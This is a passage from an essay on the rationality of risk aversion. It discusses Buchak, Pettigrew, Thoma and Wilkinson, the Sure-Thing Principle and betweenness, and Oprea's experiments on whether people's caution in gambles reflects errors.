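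A score of −3.42 for Treatment 2 consists of −1.8 in instrumental value and −1.62 in intrinsic value. It doesn't tell us when she minds having run the risk. At least three patterns give the same total:

| When she minds the risk | Extra value if she loses 18 years (chance 0.1) | Extra value if she loses none (chance 0.9) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only if it goes badly | −16.2 | 0 | −1.62 |
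| Equally either way | −1.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Only if it goes well | 0 | −1.8 | −1.62 |

### Putting the risk into the outcome

Pettigrew wants to allow every choice that Buchak allows but keep expected utility, which he defends with a separate argument. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, he proposes describing each outcome as including the act that produced it. Losing no years after Treatment 2 is then a different outcome from losing no years without any gamble. A cautious patient can give the two outcomes different utilities, average the utilities in the ordinary way, and still choose Treatment 1.

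Buchak raised two objections to such proposals in her book. One is that they leave the theory with almost no content. If every outcome includes its act, no outcome belongs to more than one act, so almost nothing limits the utilities we may assign. Treatment 2 needs a score of −3.42. We can get that from −34.2 for the bad outcome and 0 for the good one, or from −19.62 and −1.62. We can even say that the person choosing thinks the bad outcome 50% likely and gives it −6.84 and the good one 0. We could no longer infer what she believes or wants from her choices, or use her choice between two acts to predict how she will choose between two others.

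Pettigrew doesn't think this is fatal, but he avoids it by adding a rule that we multiply the utility of getting an outcome for certain by the outcome's decision weight divided by its probability. In Treatment 2 the multiplier is 0.19/0.1 = 1.9 for the bad outcome and 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 for the good one. With this rule, a person's preferences determine a single credence function. Buchak had thought no such rule could be consistent, because we can list two equally good outcomes of an act in either order, and the order would change their multipliers. Pettigrew treats equally good outcomes together, and Buchak accepts that this works.

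She then raises a new difficulty. Utility has no natural zero, so moving the zero shouldn't change any fact about the patient. With Pettigrew's multipliers, it does. Here are the redescribed utilities if she has 20 years left and we set the zero either at losing nothing or at having no years left:

| Zero of the scale | 18 years lost for certain | 18 years lost through Treatment 2 | None lost, for certain | None lost, through Treatment 2 | Score of Treatment 2 |
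| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No years lost | −18 | −34.2 | 0 | 0 | −3.42 |
| No years left | 2 | 3.8 | 20 | 18 | 16.58 |

Both rows lead her to choose Treatment 1, which scores −2 on one scale and 18 on the other. But a loss through the gamble is worse for her than the same loss for certain in the top row, and better in the bottom row. In Buchak's own example, the best outcome of a gamble ranks last on one scale and first on another. If there is a fact about which of these outcomes a person prefers, Pettigrew's utilities can't represent it.

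Pettigrew's explanation of the multipliers fits only the bottom row. He suggests that a cautious person values a good result less when she was lucky to get it, and a bad result more when the gamble at least gave her a chance of something better. Many cautious people would say the opposite about bad results, because losing a gamble they could have avoided adds regret to the loss.

Buchak's objection succeeds against Pettigrew's rule, but it doesn't refute redescription in general. If we subtract an amount for risk instead of multiplying, as Weirich does, moving the zero point of the utility scale shifts every utility equally and preserves their order. But we then lose the rule for dividing the penalty between the good outcome and the bad one.

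Stefánsson and Bradley have a partial answer to the charge that their theory is empty. Different acts can offer the same chances of the same things, so the value a person gives to a 10% chance of losing 18 years applies to every act that offers that chance. Their theory does little to constrain how that value relates to the value of a 20% chance. But orthodox theory does just as little to constrain how the value of 50 dollars relates to the value of 60, and few people call it empty for that reason.

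Buchak's other objection is that redescription misstates what cautious people care about. On her view, only ends should have utilities, and including an act in the description of its outcome mixes ends with means. Pettigrew answers with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone may think it worse to kill a prisoner herself than for a firing squad to shoot him, although he dies either way, and nobody thinks her irrational for caring how he dies. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat money differently. The value of money received for certain can serve as a reference point, and the riskiness of the act that yields the money can raise or lower that value.

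The example shows that people may care about the act as well as the result, but not that Bob does. The woman who refuses to shoot would insist that killing the prisoner is different from letting him be killed. Bob may well say that 100 dollars is the same to him however he gets it, and that he turned down the coin flip because he might have ended up with nothing.

### When the gamble pays off

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma describes a lucky patient who gets Treatment 2 against her preference and loses no years. On the third-component view, the patient has everything she desired, whereas the desire view seems to imply that she missed out on something.

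The table of three patterns shows that the desire view can also imply that the lucky patient missed out on nothing. If she minds having run a risk only when it goes badly, a desire about chances fully explains her caution, yet she loses nothing by a lucky gamble. So judging that she missed out on nothing doesn't refute the desire view. A reader who is confident that she did miss out on something has a better argument, this time against the third-component view, which doesn't allow for such a loss.

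That confidence may be misplaced, because Thoma's version of the case includes things that could make people say yes even if they don't value chances. The patient may have spent weeks worrying, and worry is an ordinary bad outcome. She may also resent the person who ignored her preference, but that is a complaint about how someone treated her. We can remove both by changing the story so that a pharmacy mixes up two bottles while she is unconscious. She receives Treatment 2 by accident and loses no years, and nobody ever finds out. It is then much harder to say what she has lost.

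Some people will still feel that something bad happened to her. A driver who learns that her brakes were close to failing all last week is shaken, even though she got home every day. She could be judging that the danger was bad in itself, but she could as easily be feeling delayed fear. Knowing that things turned out well can also distort judgment in the opposite direction, by making it easy to forget what might have happened.

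A better-known case seems to support the value of chances, but it concerns fairness. If two patients need the only available kidney, many people think a lottery gives the loser something worth having, even though she gets no kidney. The economist Peter Diamond raised this intuition against expected utility theory in 1967, and Stefánsson and Bradley say their approach has the advantage of accommodating it. The loser's interest in the lottery is an interest in fair treatment by whoever allocates the kidney, whereas nobody treats Bob unfairly by offering him a coin flip.

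The intuition also varies with the person we imagine. A climber who learns there was a hidden net below her may feel cheated, even though she reached the top. A saver who learns that her pension was in risky shares for a year, but still ended at exactly the planned amount, may be furious with the fund manager, but she still has her whole pension. The climber and the saver seem to have different kinds of attitude. Thoma allows that both kinds may play a part in people's actual risk attitudes, and sees no obvious reason for rationality to permit only one.

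### An experiment on wanting to win

Thoma cites a 2022 paper by Cohen, Maril, Bleicher and Nissan-Rozen as potential evidence that both kinds are at work. In two experiments, they told people the probability of winning an item and asked how much they desired to win it. They didn't ask directly how much people valued having had a certain chance, given that they won. That question presupposes such attitudes, and participants who had none might have read it as a question about something else.

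Participants reported a stronger desire to win when the probability was high. People who cared only about the item would have no reason to answer this way. In Jeffrey's theory they should do the reverse, because the desirability of winning is measured by how much it improves on what the person already has. If an item is worth 100 to someone, a 90% chance of it is already worth 90, so winning adds only 10, while winning on a 10% chance adds 90. The answers therefore suggest that participants, unlike Ruth, valued a likely win more than an unlikely one.

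A few participants could have produced this result by misunderstanding the question, for instance by rating how much they would like the lottery ticket. To check this, the researchers removed three people with extreme answers, whose average desire was between 5 and 13 times higher when the probability was high. The effect remained statistically significant in both experiments (p < 0.001).

This is decent evidence that the chance of getting something can affect how much people want it, as we would expect if the desire view were right. Another possible explanation is that people hold back from wanting what they probably won't get, to avoid disappointment. That would lower their ratings for unlikely prizes even if they placed no value on chances.

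The evidence that *both* kinds of attitude exist is weaker. A risk attitude of Buchak's sort affects how a person chooses between gambles, but not how much she wants each outcome, so it can't be detected from ratings of how much people want to win. The ratings also don't show that a desire about chances makes anyone choose cautiously. The questions were also about winning, while the patient who refuses Treatment 2 is mainly concerned about what she might lose. A closer test of her attitude would ask people how much they would mind a loss, and vary how likely it had been.

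## Can a risk attitude be mistaken, as a belief can?

A wish may be odd or imprudent, but it can't be false. If the patient's caution is a desire about chances, or a policy for pursuing her other desires, a doctor who disagrees with it can say only that he would choose differently. On the quasi-epistemic view he can say more, because her caution may be incorrect. There are three different mistakes he might accuse her of:

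- She has the probabilities wrong. Her decision weights are her real beliefs about what will happen, and they don't match the facts.
- She misjudges which choices serve her ends. The correct attitude needn't be neutral: as Wilkinson (2022) notes in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, there might be one objectively correct attitude to risk, and it might be a cautious one.
- She departs from the average. Only neutrality is rational, so every other attitude is an error. Briggs describes the claim that ideal rationality is risk-neutral as a central commitment of expected utility theory.

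### Are decision weights false probabilities?

Economists often call a risk function like r(p) = p² "pessimistic" and one like r(p) = √p "optimistic". The words seem natural because the decision weights in any single gamble add up to 1, as probabilities do. Weights of 0.19 and 0.81 look like the beliefs of someone who expects things to go badly, but the mathematics doesn't settle whether they are beliefs. Buchak describes her formula as a generalisation of one that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982.

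To test the idea, suppose a bag holds ten balls, one of them red, so that the patient's credence in drawing red is 0.1. The weight she gives to red also depends on her probability of getting something strictly better, as Easwaran points out. If we call that probability q, then with r(p) = p² the weight is:

$$(q + 0.1)^2 - q^2 = 0.01 + 0.2q$$

This gives a weight of 0.01 when red brings the best result (q = 0) and 0.19 when it brings the worst (q = 0.9). When better and worse results are equally likely, the weight is 0.10. If the patient's weights were beliefs, she would have to think red 19% likely when it would lose her 18 years and 1% likely when it would gain her 18, although the bag is the same each time.

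Some people may be pessimists, who think an outcome more likely when it would be worse for them. Buchak's test with a prize on heads or tails doesn't exclude them. If a pessimist thinks heads unlikely whenever she bets on heads, and tails unlikely whenever she bets on tails, she will be indifferent between the two bets, just like someone who thinks the coin is fair. No set of bets can tell the two apart, because a pessimist whose beliefs shift by the right amount makes all the choices that Buchak's formula predicts.

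When asked, the patient says that ten out of a hundred people who take Treatment 2 will lose 18 years, and that she has no reason to think she is unluckier than the rest. If her beliefs were distorted, she would have to say that her own chance was 19%, while a friend reading the same leaflet would say 10%. Most people would give up such a belief once someone pointed this out. A patient who says 10%, means it, and still wants Treatment 1 doesn't have a false belief about the odds. A critic could insist that her real belief is whatever drives her choice, but then "belief" just means a decision weight, and nobody has shown that a decision weight ought to match a frequency.

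Caution can also affect the credences people start from. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, discusses Pettigrew's later proposal that people may rationally differ in these credences because they feel differently about the risk of error. But such a starting credence is the same whether red would be good news or bad, so it can't produce 0.19 in one case and 0.01 in the other.

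### Preferences and best estimates

When we choose between acts, we don't know how much each will turn out to be worth, so it seems reasonable to make the best estimates we can and prefer the act with the highest one. Pettigrew argues against Buchak in *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014) that anyone who violates expected utility theory has preferences that don't match their estimates, even if they have the odds right.

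Buchak illustrates the argument with a fair coin and three options:

| Option | Worth if heads | Worth if tails | Average | REU with r(p) = p² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on heads | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| No bet | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

We can treat the last two columns as rival sets of estimates and measure each estimate's error by squaring its distance from the truth. If the coin lands heads, the averages are wrong by 50 on each bet, for a total error of 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. The cautious numbers are wrong by 75 on one bet and 25 on the other, for a total of 5,625 + 625 = 6,250. If the coin lands tails, the two bets swap places and the totals are the same, so the averages are closer to the truth either way. Pettigrew proves more generally that, for anyone who departs from expected utility, some other set of estimates is closer to the truth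 in every possible case.

Buchak answers that the cautious person's estimates are poor only if we weight all errors equally. The cautious person minds overrating a losing bet more than underrating one that pays 100. If we multiply the squared error on each bet by her decision weights, 0.75 if the bet loses and 0.25 if it wins, an estimate of 25 has a weighted error of 0.75 × 625 + 0.25 × 5,625 = 1,875, while an estimate of 50 has one of 2,500. This doesn't vindicate the cautious person, since the calculation relies on the disputed weights, but weighting errors equally relies on rejecting them.

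I think Buchak's other reply is better in substance. She denies that the value of an act as a means is an estimate of anything. The patient can agree that 1.8 years is the best estimate of what she will lose with Treatment 2, and still choose Treatment 1 because it rules out a disaster, without being wrong about any quantity. Pettigrew needs the further premise that only estimates should guide her preferences, and a cautious person rejects that premise. The drawback, which Buchak admits, is that her theory can't describe people as trying to estimate the value of their acts accurately.

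Pettigrew himself doesn't conclude that the patient should take Treatment 2, since redescribing the outcomes lets her prefer Treatment 1 and still follow her estimates.

### The Sure-Thing Principle

Other critics look for inconsistency between a cautious person's choices. The *Sure-Thing Principle* holds that if two options have the same result in some event, a person's preference between them shouldn't depend on what that shared result is. Maurice's preferences in the Allais choices violate it. This is easiest to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides what he wins, an arrangement similar to one that Arif Ahmed uses in his review of Buchak's book:

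| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| L3 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

L1 and L2 pay the same in the last column, as do L3 and L4, so that column gives no reason to choose one over the other in either case. In the remaining columns, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. Yet Maurice prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3.

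Buchak rejects the Sure-Thing Principle. On her view, the million on tickets 12–100 matters to the comparison because it turns L4 into a guarantee, whereas nothing makes L2 a guarantee. To answer her, a critic has to show that violating the principle has a drawback Maurice himself would mind. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, finds one in series of choices.

Maurice could face such a series. As before, his risk function is r(p) = p², and he assigns a utility of 1 to one million dollars and 2 to five million. He therefore values L4 at 1 and L3 at 0.9901. Before he chooses between them, someone offers him 100 dollars to hear whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven.

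- If he hears that it is, L4 will pay a million for certain and L3 has a 10/11 chance of paying five million. L3 now scores 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65, so he will take L3.
- If he hears that it isn't, both lotteries pay a million and it makes no difference which he takes.

Listening would therefore leave him with the prospects of L3 and an extra 100 dollars. He would rather have L4, so he turns down the information and the money. But he could have listened, kept the 100 dollars and chosen L4 whatever he heard. Decision theorists call his choices *dominated*, because this alternative would have left him 100 dollars better off whichever ticket won.

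Whether Maurice has to choose this way depends on how he deals with his future choices. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and carries it out. He listens, takes the money and picks L4, so he loses nothing. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want later and treats that as fixed. He refuses to listen, because he knows he would end up with L3 if he did.

In Buchak's view, even the sophisticated chooser isn't irrational. He can't choose the better plan at any moment, because he has no more control over his later choice than over another person's. Similarly, two people may each do the best they can, given what the other will do, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, yet most theorists don't call either of them irrational. Briggs objects that a plan can be available to Maurice even if he can never choose all of it at once, because he can take every step in it.

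I doubt many people could accept Buchak's defence of the sophisticated chooser, since it requires Maurice to regard himself an hour from now as somebody else. She grants that her theory can't combine sophisticated choice with the idea that norms of rationality apply to a person over time. Resolute choice is the more natural answer, especially if a risk attitude resembles a resolution, as she and Murray suggest. But when Maurice hears that the ticket is among the first eleven, resolute choice requires him to stick to the sure million and turn down a gamble he would gladly have taken on its own.

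Ahmed makes a related argument. Before Maurice hears the information, he thinks that acting on it would be a bad way to pursue his ends. But he can foresee that after he hears it, whatever it is, he will think that acting on it is a good way, or at least no worse. Ahmed concludes that Maurice must regard himself as making a mistake in at least one of the two cases.

Buchak replies, in a passage Ahmed quotes, that true information can still mislead. If ticket 1 is the winner, hearing "among the first eleven" raises Maurice's credence that the winner is among tickets 2–11 from 10% to 91%, and he takes L3 and gets nothing. She adds that neither his earlier nor his later point of view is better. But an expected utility maximiser can be misled in the same way, and he never pays to avoid such free information, because he expects it to improve his choices on average. I think Ahmed's objection is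 the most damaging of these, because it relies on Maurice's own judgment of his choices instead of a principle he can reject. It applies only if Maurice would act on the information, since he can hear it without harm if he is resolute and keeps to his original plan.

Even if this shows that Maurice's pair of preferences is irrational, it doesn't establish which of them he should change. He could become consistent either by choosing the gamble L3 over the sure million or by choosing L2 over L1 and so becoming more cautious.

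### Tossing a coin between equals

Buchak's formula also violates *betweenness*, which requires that a person who is indifferent between two options also be indifferent to letting chance pick one of them for her. In *Rational risk-aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) argue that philosophers have overlooked this principle and that it is a compelling requirement of rationality.

The patient with r(p) = p² provides an example. She is indifferent between Treatment 2 and a certain loss of 3.42 years. Suppose a coin toss decides which she gets. She then has a 5% chance of losing 18 years, a 50% chance of losing 3.42 and a 45% chance of losing none:

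$$-18 + 0.95^2 \times 14.58 + 0.45^2 \times 3.42 \approx -4.15$$

Whichever way the coin lands, she will get something she rates at −3.42, yet she would give up almost nine more months of life to avoid the toss. The formula has this effect because halving her chance of losing nothing, from 90% to 45%, cuts the weight of that chance from 0.81 to 0.20.

Buchak could answer, as she does about the Sure-Thing Principle, that the value of a gamble depends on its whole distribution of outcomes, and the toss creates a new distribution. That explains why the mixture might differ in value from its parts. It is harder to see why a cautious person should want to pay to avoid the mixture, when one of its parts already carried twice the chance of disaster.

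But Williamson and Bottomley aren't arguing for neutrality, because they think expected utility theory forbids a range of reasonable preferences. They also object that neither expected utility theory nor Buchak's theory lets a person treat risk differently when she gambles with loose change and with millions. They favour *weighted-linear utility theory*, in which an outcome's extra weight depends on what the outcome is, not on its rank in the gamble. If the patient gives a loss of 18 years about 2.1 times the weight of losing nothing, its share of the total weight in Treatment 2 is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.90), or 0.19 as before. She still chooses Treatment 1, and she now rates a coin toss between two equally good options the same as either option. So if rationality requires betweenness, she can satisfy it without accepting a riskier treatment.

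### One bet and a hundred

On Buchak's theory, the value of a gamble depends on which other gambles come with it. Briggs considers this a practical drawback, because a cautious person can't always split a large decision into smaller ones. Buchak replies that the person often can, for instance when every result in one part is worse than every result in the other. Thoma (2019) bases a bigger objection on the same feature in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*.

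The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin flip to win 200 dollars or lose 100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, these would earn 5,000 dollars on average, with well under a half per cent chance of an overall loss. Samuelson proved, however, that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the hundred bets must also refuse the hundred.

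Buchak's theory does better here. Suppose the colleague values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². A single bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so he refuses it. With this risk function, the score of any gamble equals the average value of the worse of two independent plays. Two runs of a hundred bets will typically differ by much less than 5,000 dollars, so even the worse run is usually profitable.

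| Number of bets | Average winnings | REU | REU per bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | −12.5 | −6.3 |
| 3 | 150 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 500 | 236 | 23.6 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4,155 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 47,324 | 47.3 |

Thoma gives the score for a hundred bets as 4,004.56, a little below the exact figure. Average winnings grow in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical spread grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. The score per bet therefore approaches the plain average of 50 as the series gets longer, and the colleague accepts any series of three or more bets.

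So far this looks like a point in Buchak's favour. Thoma turns it against her by asking what happens when the bets arrive one at a time, as they do in life. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost every small gamble a person faces is one of many, including choices about investments, lunch and whether to trust the train.
2. A rational person tries to choose as she would if she could consider all those gambles together, because a narrower view leaves out things that matter to her.
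3. If she is resolute, she picks the best overall plan and sticks to it.
4. For a person with a cautious risk function, the best overall plan is to accept nearly every small gamble that is favourable on average.

She should therefore treat small gambles much as a risk-neutral person does. The colleague who refuses a single flip has looked at it in isolation. Yet he was probably already taking less favourable gambles every day, as Thoma remarks, by holding retirement savings in shares.

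If this is right, many cautious people are pursuing their own ends badly by their own standard of caution. Their mistake isn't about probabilities, and it doesn't come from a wrong risk function. This is the clearest case I know of in which a risk attitude, as shown in choices, could be a bad judgment about means.

A defender of everyday caution can reject the third step. A sophisticated chooser who knows that exactly a hundred bets are coming will refuse the last one, because by then it is a single bet. Knowing that, he will refuse the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. But he would also pay up to about 4,155 dollars to be forced to accept all hundred, which makes his refusals look unwise. Thoma adds that the backward reasoning fails if he never knows which bet will be his last.

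One could instead reject the second step and let people group their gambles however they like. Thoma replies that the risk function then explains very little. The same person, with the same r(p) = p², will refuse bets she considers two at a time and accept bets she considers three at a time. Buchak's theory was supposed to describe a steady trait, such as prudence, but choices that change with the grouping don't seem to reflect one. I think the objection applies to the coin flips and restaurant choices philosophers often use as examples. Whether it applies equally to more serious choices depends on whether their outcomes also average out.

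### Where the averages don't come to the rescue

Wilkinson proves that cautious theories move towards risk neutrality as gambles are repeated, but he points out that this requires a large enough number of gambles. For any finite number, some stakes are too high for this to hold. A person chooses a career only a few times, and Harry Truman decided only once whether to use nuclear weapons on Japan. Near the end of life, a person has few gambles left to combine with the present one.

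The required number of repetitions can be enormous even for modest stakes. One of Wilkinson's examples compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The gamble is 1% better on average, but a person with r(p) = p² needs roughly 320,000 repetitions before she prefers it. Wilkinson gives the number as 11, but that must be a slip, because 11 tries have about a 90% chance of curing nobody. The correction strengthens his case, since nobody makes that many donations. If two options are equal on average, a cautious person will keep preferring the safer one however often she faces the choice.

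The argument also doesn't apply to the patient choosing between treatments. Other risks to her lifespan could in principle be so large that the risk of Treatment 2 hardly matters, which would make it the better choice for her. But if those other risks are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, their combined standard deviation would have to be about 40 years, and she has only 20 years left.

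Repetition can have a different effect when a loss is ruinous. The colleague's losses are small, and he can play again after each one. Suppose instead that someone repeatedly stakes all her money on a coin toss that either triples it or wipes it out. After ten rounds her average wealth is about 58 times her starting wealth, but she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left. With r(p) = p², one round is worth 0.75 of her present wealth to her, and ten rounds are worth less than 0.06 of it. Repetition makes this gamble worse for a cautious person because the stakes multiply and one loss ends the series. A treatment that may kill the patient can also end the series with one loss.

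Much of this is compatible with Thoma's main conclusion, because she limits it to small stakes. She thinks a theory that agrees with expected utility theory about small gambles offers no real alternative to it. Wilkinson disagrees, arguing that we most need a theory to be right when the stakes are highest. He seems clearly correct about choices made on another person's behalf, where the hard cases involve high stakes, such as surgery or life savings.

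### When would an individual's caution be an error?

If decision weights are false beliefs, they are errors that particular people make, and a doctor can check for one by asking the patient how many people in a hundred she expects to lose 18 years. If she gives the correct answer, ten, he has found no error of this kind, whatever weight her choice implies.

If the error is a misjudgment about means, whether someone has made it depends on the standard we use. Thoma's argument uses a standard that a person can hardly reject, because it consists of her own ends and her own risk function. It would show that someone who refuses Samuelson's bet every day for years is doing badly by that standard. It wouldn't show that the patient is wrong to want Treatment 1. An objectively correct degree of caution could show that, but a critic would need to say what the degree is and how he knows. He would also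 have to accept that bold people may be the ones who are mistaken. If the correct risk function were p², for example, a risk-neutral patient who asked for Treatment 2 would be making a mistake.

Only the claim that everyone must be risk-neutral would show, without further evidence about her, that the cautious patient is mistaken. If that claim is true, she is wrong to choose Treatment 1, given that she values every year equally and accepts the 10% figure. But the arguments from sure things and betweenness don't establish it, because they concern how a person's preferences fit together, and her choice by itself violates neither principle. Expected utility theory can represent that choice with a curve such as the square root of the years she has left, even though she says that each year matters as much as the last.

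To call her choice a mistake, a critic must also claim that the utilities in the average have to measure only how much she values the years. Theorists who treat utility as a summary of preferences don't accept that, and Pettigrew deliberately includes the patient's attitude to risk in the utilities. So someone could fully accept expected utility theory and still have no grounds for calling her choice wrong.

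## Do experiments show that people's risk attitudes are errors?

The example stipulates that the patient who prefers Treatment 1 has read her leaflet correctly and knows what she values. In real life, someone who turns down a good bet may have misread the odds or guessed instead of doing the sum, and he might accept if somebody went through the figures with him. If most caution arises in this way, the patient in the example is a rare case, and a doctor should usually suspect a mistake when a patient is cautious. Several groups of economists have run experiments that bear on how common such mistakes are.

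### Signs of an error

If caution comes from misunderstanding, it should shrink as people understand their options better. It should also appear in problems that require similar calculations but involve no risk, because people would be getting the calculations wrong in both. And people should abandon a cautious choice once someone shows them the mistake.

A desire about chances should behave differently from an error. A person who dislikes being exposed to a bad chance has nothing to dislike when every payment is certain, and a clearer explanation of the odds gives her no reason to stop disliking that exposure. The same is true of someone with a settled policy of securing a decent minimum. On either view, her caution should last from month to month and remain after she reflects on it. The predictions of the desire view and the third-component view differ mainly on whether a person is equally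 cautious with money, health and other goods, as Buchak's single risk function implies.

These signs aren't conclusive, since people can hold a false belief for decades or change their values after one conversation. The experiments also don't test the claim that everyone must be risk-neutral. By that standard, someone could understand a gamble perfectly, think about it for a year, refuse it, and still be irrational. The experiments can only test whether people's caution depends on mistakes that they would themselves recognise.

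### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether people act cautiously even when there is no risk. He showed people a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing 25 dollars each and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a computer opens one box at random and pays out what is inside. In the other version, which Oprea calls a *deterministic mirror*, the computer opens all the boxes, adds up the money and divides by 100, so the participant receives 22.50 dollars for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at more or less than 22.50 dollars is making a mistake that can only cost them money.

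Oprea recruited 184 people online and gave them twelve tasks, each in both versions. The lotteries produced what psychologists call the *fourfold pattern*. People valued a small chance of a gain at more than its average and a large chance of a gain at less. They gave up more than the average loss to escape a small chance of a loss, but gambled to avoid a likely one. This pattern is among the main evidence for *prospect theory*, the best-known account of how people actually choose under risk. The theory explains the pattern by decision weights that differ from probabilities.

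The mirrors produced the same pattern at about 97% of the strength, although they contained no probabilities to misweigh. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains, was about 80% as strong in the mirrors. People who deviated more from the average in one version also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62 for deviations in the usual direction. If the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk, we would expect everyone to show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, but only 14% of participants did.

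Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to cause these patterns. Oprea repeated the experiment with four boxes instead of a hundred, and the results hardly changed. He suspects that people make a rough guess to avoid the effort of thinking the problem through. The patterns were stronger among people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers or did badly on a short test of reflective thinking. They were weaker among 113 students playing for five times as much money. In that group, the mirrors showed 82% of the fourfold pattern and 54% of the loss aversion found in the lotteries.

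Oprea claims that the prices people put on lotteries are an unreliable guide to their attitudes to risk, because much of what those prices show comes from guessing. He doesn't claim that people have no such attitudes.

### How rough guesses imitate caution

A post on the blog Data Colada objects that Oprea's paper doesn't discuss exactly how complexity leads to the same predictions as prospect theory. Oprea does list several mechanisms that other researchers have proposed, but his experiment doesn't tell them apart. For example, the economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford suggest that people have only an imprecise sense of the numbers in a gamble. They compensate by adjusting their estimates towards what they would ordinarily expect, much as someone judging a distance in fog relies on how far away such things usually are.

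This can make people refuse small gambles even if they don't mind risk at all. Suppose a prize twice as large as the sure amount feels only 1.74 times as large (2 to the power of 0.8). A coin flip for 100 dollars then feels worse than a sure 50, and the prize has to reach about 119 dollars before the two seem equally good.

The same kind of compromise can produce the fourfold pattern. The third column of the table below shows the valuations of someone who estimates each average and then moves her answer a fifth of the way towards the middle of the range. The middle is $12.50 for gains and −$12.50 for losses. The last column shows the valuations of someone who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p².

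| Gamble | Average | Rough guess | Steady caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of winning $25 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | 22.50 | 20.50 | 20.25 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −2.50 | −4.50 | −4.75 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −22.50 | −20.50 | −24.75 |

The rough guesser and the cautious person give almost the same answers for a likely gain and an unlikely loss. They differ over an unlikely gain and a likely loss, where the rough guesser seems to enjoy risk. So the fourfold pattern is not good evidence of the steady caution that philosophers argue about, and showing that the pattern comes from guessing would do little to show that such caution is an error.

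It would still matter to the doctor, because Treatment 2 carries a small chance of a large loss, and guessing and caution can look alike in such cases. Suppose a patient who guesses roughly moves her estimate 22.5% of the way from the true average, −1.8 years, towards the middle of the range, −9 years. She will value Treatment 2 at −3.42 years, exactly as the cautious patient does. The doctor could tell the two apart by asking them to choose between losing 17 years for certain and a 90% chance of losing 18. The cautious patient would take the certain loss because she values the gamble at −17.82 years, while the rough guesser would take the gamble because she values it at −14.58 years.

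People who rely on their expectations still misjudge this particular gamble, even though doing so may be sensible when the numbers are unclear. A doctor who has the exact figures has no reason to copy their misjudgment.

### Were the participants confused?

Oprea's comparison depends on his participants knowing that the mirrors were riskless. If they took the mirrors for lotteries, they would have applied their ordinary attitudes to risk in both versions, and the match would not be evidence of error. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that the design confused people. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. They also violated dominance five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. (A person violates dominance if, for instance, she puts a higher price on a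 10% chance of 25 dollars than on a 25% chance of it.) Among the quarter who answered every comprehension question correctly, the median valuation of the mirrors was at or near the right amount, while the median valuation of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that this result depends on using medians. Among the same careful quarter of participants, the mean valuation of the mirrors was still wrong in the familiar direction in every task he analysed, and about three quarters of individual deviations were in that direction.

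Both sides can be right about the data. Suppose that four people in five correctly value the 90-box mirror at $22.50 and the fifth picks a number at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so they pull the group's mean down to $20.50, but the median stays at $22.50. For the 10-box mirror, the random answers pull the mean up from $2.50 to $4.50. These means match the rough guesser's figures in the table above, even though nobody in the group made a slightly imprecise guess. On average, the errors go in the familiar direction because there is more room for error on one side of the right answer.

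The mean supports Oprea's claim that careless answers tend to resemble what prospect theory predicts, but the median is more informative about whether risk attitudes are errors. It suggests that a typical person who understood the rules priced the riskless boxes correctly and still departed from the boxes' average value when the risk was real.

Oprea also denies that wrong answers to the comprehension questions show lasting confusion. He designed the questions to teach, so participants received feedback and had to correct each wrong answer before going on. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first relevant question to the last. Three questions could reveal whether participants had mistaken the mirror for a lottery, and only 10% of participants gave answers suggesting this on all three. Wrong answers also predicted odd valuations of the lotteries and the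 mirrors equally well, but if confusion about the mirrors fully explained the results, they should have predicted odd valuations only of the mirrors.

Oprea's main argument now rests on the correlation between the lottery and mirror versions, which stays about as strong among people who made no errors on the questions. That is reasonable evidence that some people bring the same careless habits to both. But a correlation only reflects differences between people, so it can't detect caution that everyone shares equally. If everyone undervalued a lottery by 2 dollars out of real caution, plus an amount that depended on how careless they were, and undervalued its mirror only through carelessness, the correlation could be perfect despite the 2 dollars of caution. Oprea's reply is compatible with this, because he says that even if complexity were the main cause of these patterns, it wouldn't follow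 that people are risk-neutral.

### Caution among people who understand the gamble

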